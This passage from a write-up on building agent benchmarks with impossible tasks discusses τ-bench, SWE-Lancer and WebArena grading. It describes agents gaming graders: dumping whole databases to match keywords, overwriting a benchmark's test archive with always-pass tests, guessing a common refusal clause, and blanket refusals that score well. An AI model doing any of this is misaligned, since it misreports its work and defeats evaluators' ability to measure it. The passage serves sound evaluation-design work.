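Deleting the first condition from the original problem creates a different flaw. Both f(x) = 5x + 5 and f(x) = −5x − 7.5 satisfy the remaining condition, but the first gives f(1) = 10 and the second gives f(1) = −12.5. These two functions show that the problem has no unique answer, and a program can check them by substitution. A benchmark with underspecified problems can therefore require two solutions with different answers, which are much harder to guess than the word "flawed".

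Agents need a fixed format for reporting the fact that blocks a task. If the grader only searches the agent's messages for the right words, the agent can pass by printing everything it has access to. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that output the whole database passed 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than an agent that did nothing. A benchmark builder can ask for one clause number, one database field and its value, and reject answers that list extra facts.

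An agent may still be able to guess the blocking fact. If most refusals in a benchmark depend on the same clause, the agent can cite that clause every time. The builder should calculate how often the most common blocking fact is correct, as for any other constant answer, and vary the reasons more if that share is high. Using a language model to judge free-form explanations would allow more kinds of reasons, but it carries the risks of leniency described earlier.

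Each impossible task can also have a feasible version, like the paired formulas described earlier. The two versions should differ only in the fact that makes the task impossible. Preferably, the agent has to look that fact up, so that the customer's request is the same in both versions.

### When a fact blocks only one route

A fact that rules out one way of doing a task may leave another open. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, and asks the agent to cancel and rebook if a change isn't possible. Under the policy, basic economy tickets can't be changed, so an agent could refuse the change and cite the right clause. But the policy also lets the agent cancel such a ticket within 24 hours of booking, and the customer booked 21 hours ago, so the agent should cancel the ticket and book a new one.

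Moving the booking time back by six hours creates an impossible version of the task, as long as no other rule makes an exception. To show that it is impossible, the agent needs one fact that rules out changing the ticket and another that rules out canceling it. A grader that required only the first would also pass an agent that had never considered canceling.

Barres and colleagues list six tools that let the airline agent change the database. The builder can check each one and confirm that none gives the customer the new flight without breaking a rule. The list of tools, the policy and the booking record together amount to a proof that the request is impossible. A grader can store that proof and check an agent's reasons against it.

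No such list exists for an agent with a general-purpose computer. Zhu and colleagues report that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software tasks, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive. An agent without the password might correctly report that it couldn't read the tests to copy the answers. But anyone can list and overwrite the archive's files without a password. An agent that replaced the tests with ones that always pass could score 100% without solving any tasks.

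That route is cheating, and a good agent shouldn't take it. A task should therefore specify which actions are allowed, because "impossible" might mean that no action would work or only that no permitted action would. On a real computer, usually no one can prove that no action would work, but it can be possible to prove that no permitted action would if the list of permitted actions is short.

Missing information raises the same difficulty. An agent that finds no phone number on a shop's contact page has ruled out only that page. The number could be on another page or in an order confirmation. A missing file may be in another folder, in the trash or attached to an email. The builder, who has the website's full data, can search all of it and be confident in the label. The agent usually can't, so even an honest and careful "it isn't there" is based only on a failed search.

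Narrowing the question can make a "no" answer checkable. An agent can settle "Do any of these five pages give a phone number?" by reading all five. But a real customer is less likely to ask the narrower question, and it tells the agent where to look, which may have been the hardest part. A benchmark builder who keeps the open question has to accept weaker evidence for "no".

### Checking where the agent looked

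A log of the agent's actions provides some evidence of whether it looked for a solution before giving up. For each impossible task, the benchmark's builder can list the places where a solution would most likely have been, then check that the agent opened them. An agent that refuses a refund without opening the booking can't have known that the ticket was non-refundable, even if the refusal was correct.

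Some evaluations already use logs in related ways. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scores τ-bench agents separately on what they did and on what they told the customer about the policy. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers rechecked runs the original grader had marked as failures. They looked first at the state of the website, then at screenshots and the result of the agent's actions, and last at the agent's final answer and notes. They gave no credit for answers the agent had inferred without evidence from a page.

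Applying that rule to "there is no phone number" takes care, because no single page shows that a number is missing. The evidence is a set of pages without one, and someone has to decide how many are enough. A strict list of required pages can also be unfair, because an agent that used the site's search function might have covered everything without opening them. Graders should therefore accept any search that covers the same content.

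A log doesn't show that the agent understood what it opened. An agent could visit every listed page and then declare the task impossible whatever it had found. Feasible twins expose this, because the same routine would miss the number when it was there. If an agent opens the right pages in both versions, finds the number in one and reports its absence in the other, its negative answer is much stronger evidence than a bare "N/A", though the agent could still have missed a number somewhere else.

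### Separate scores and trivial agents

Builders can catch the crudest problems before release by running trivial agents that do nothing, declare every task impossible, hand every customer to a human or print all the data they can reach. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the results of such agents. Of the ten benchmarks they audited, only GAIA, which included a search engine as a baseline, got credit for doing so.

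Feasible and infeasible tasks also need separate scores. On the original τ-bench airline set, an agent could score 38% by passing all 19 do-nothing tasks and none of the other 31, by passing 19 of the 31 and none of the 19, or by passing 12 of the 31 and 7 of the 19. The first agent is useless, the second gives customers things they aren't entitled to, and the third is unreliable on both kinds of task. A report should also give the share of feasible tasks that the agent declared impossible, which is missing from the SOOHAK results.

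A separate score for impossible tasks has a wide margin of error when there are few of them. For an agent that passes half of them, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 19 tasks, 8 points with WebArena's 36, and 5 points with SOOHAK's 99. A benchmark builder who wants to compare how well agents recognize impossible tasks will usually need several hundred such tasks, each with a verified reason why it can't be done.
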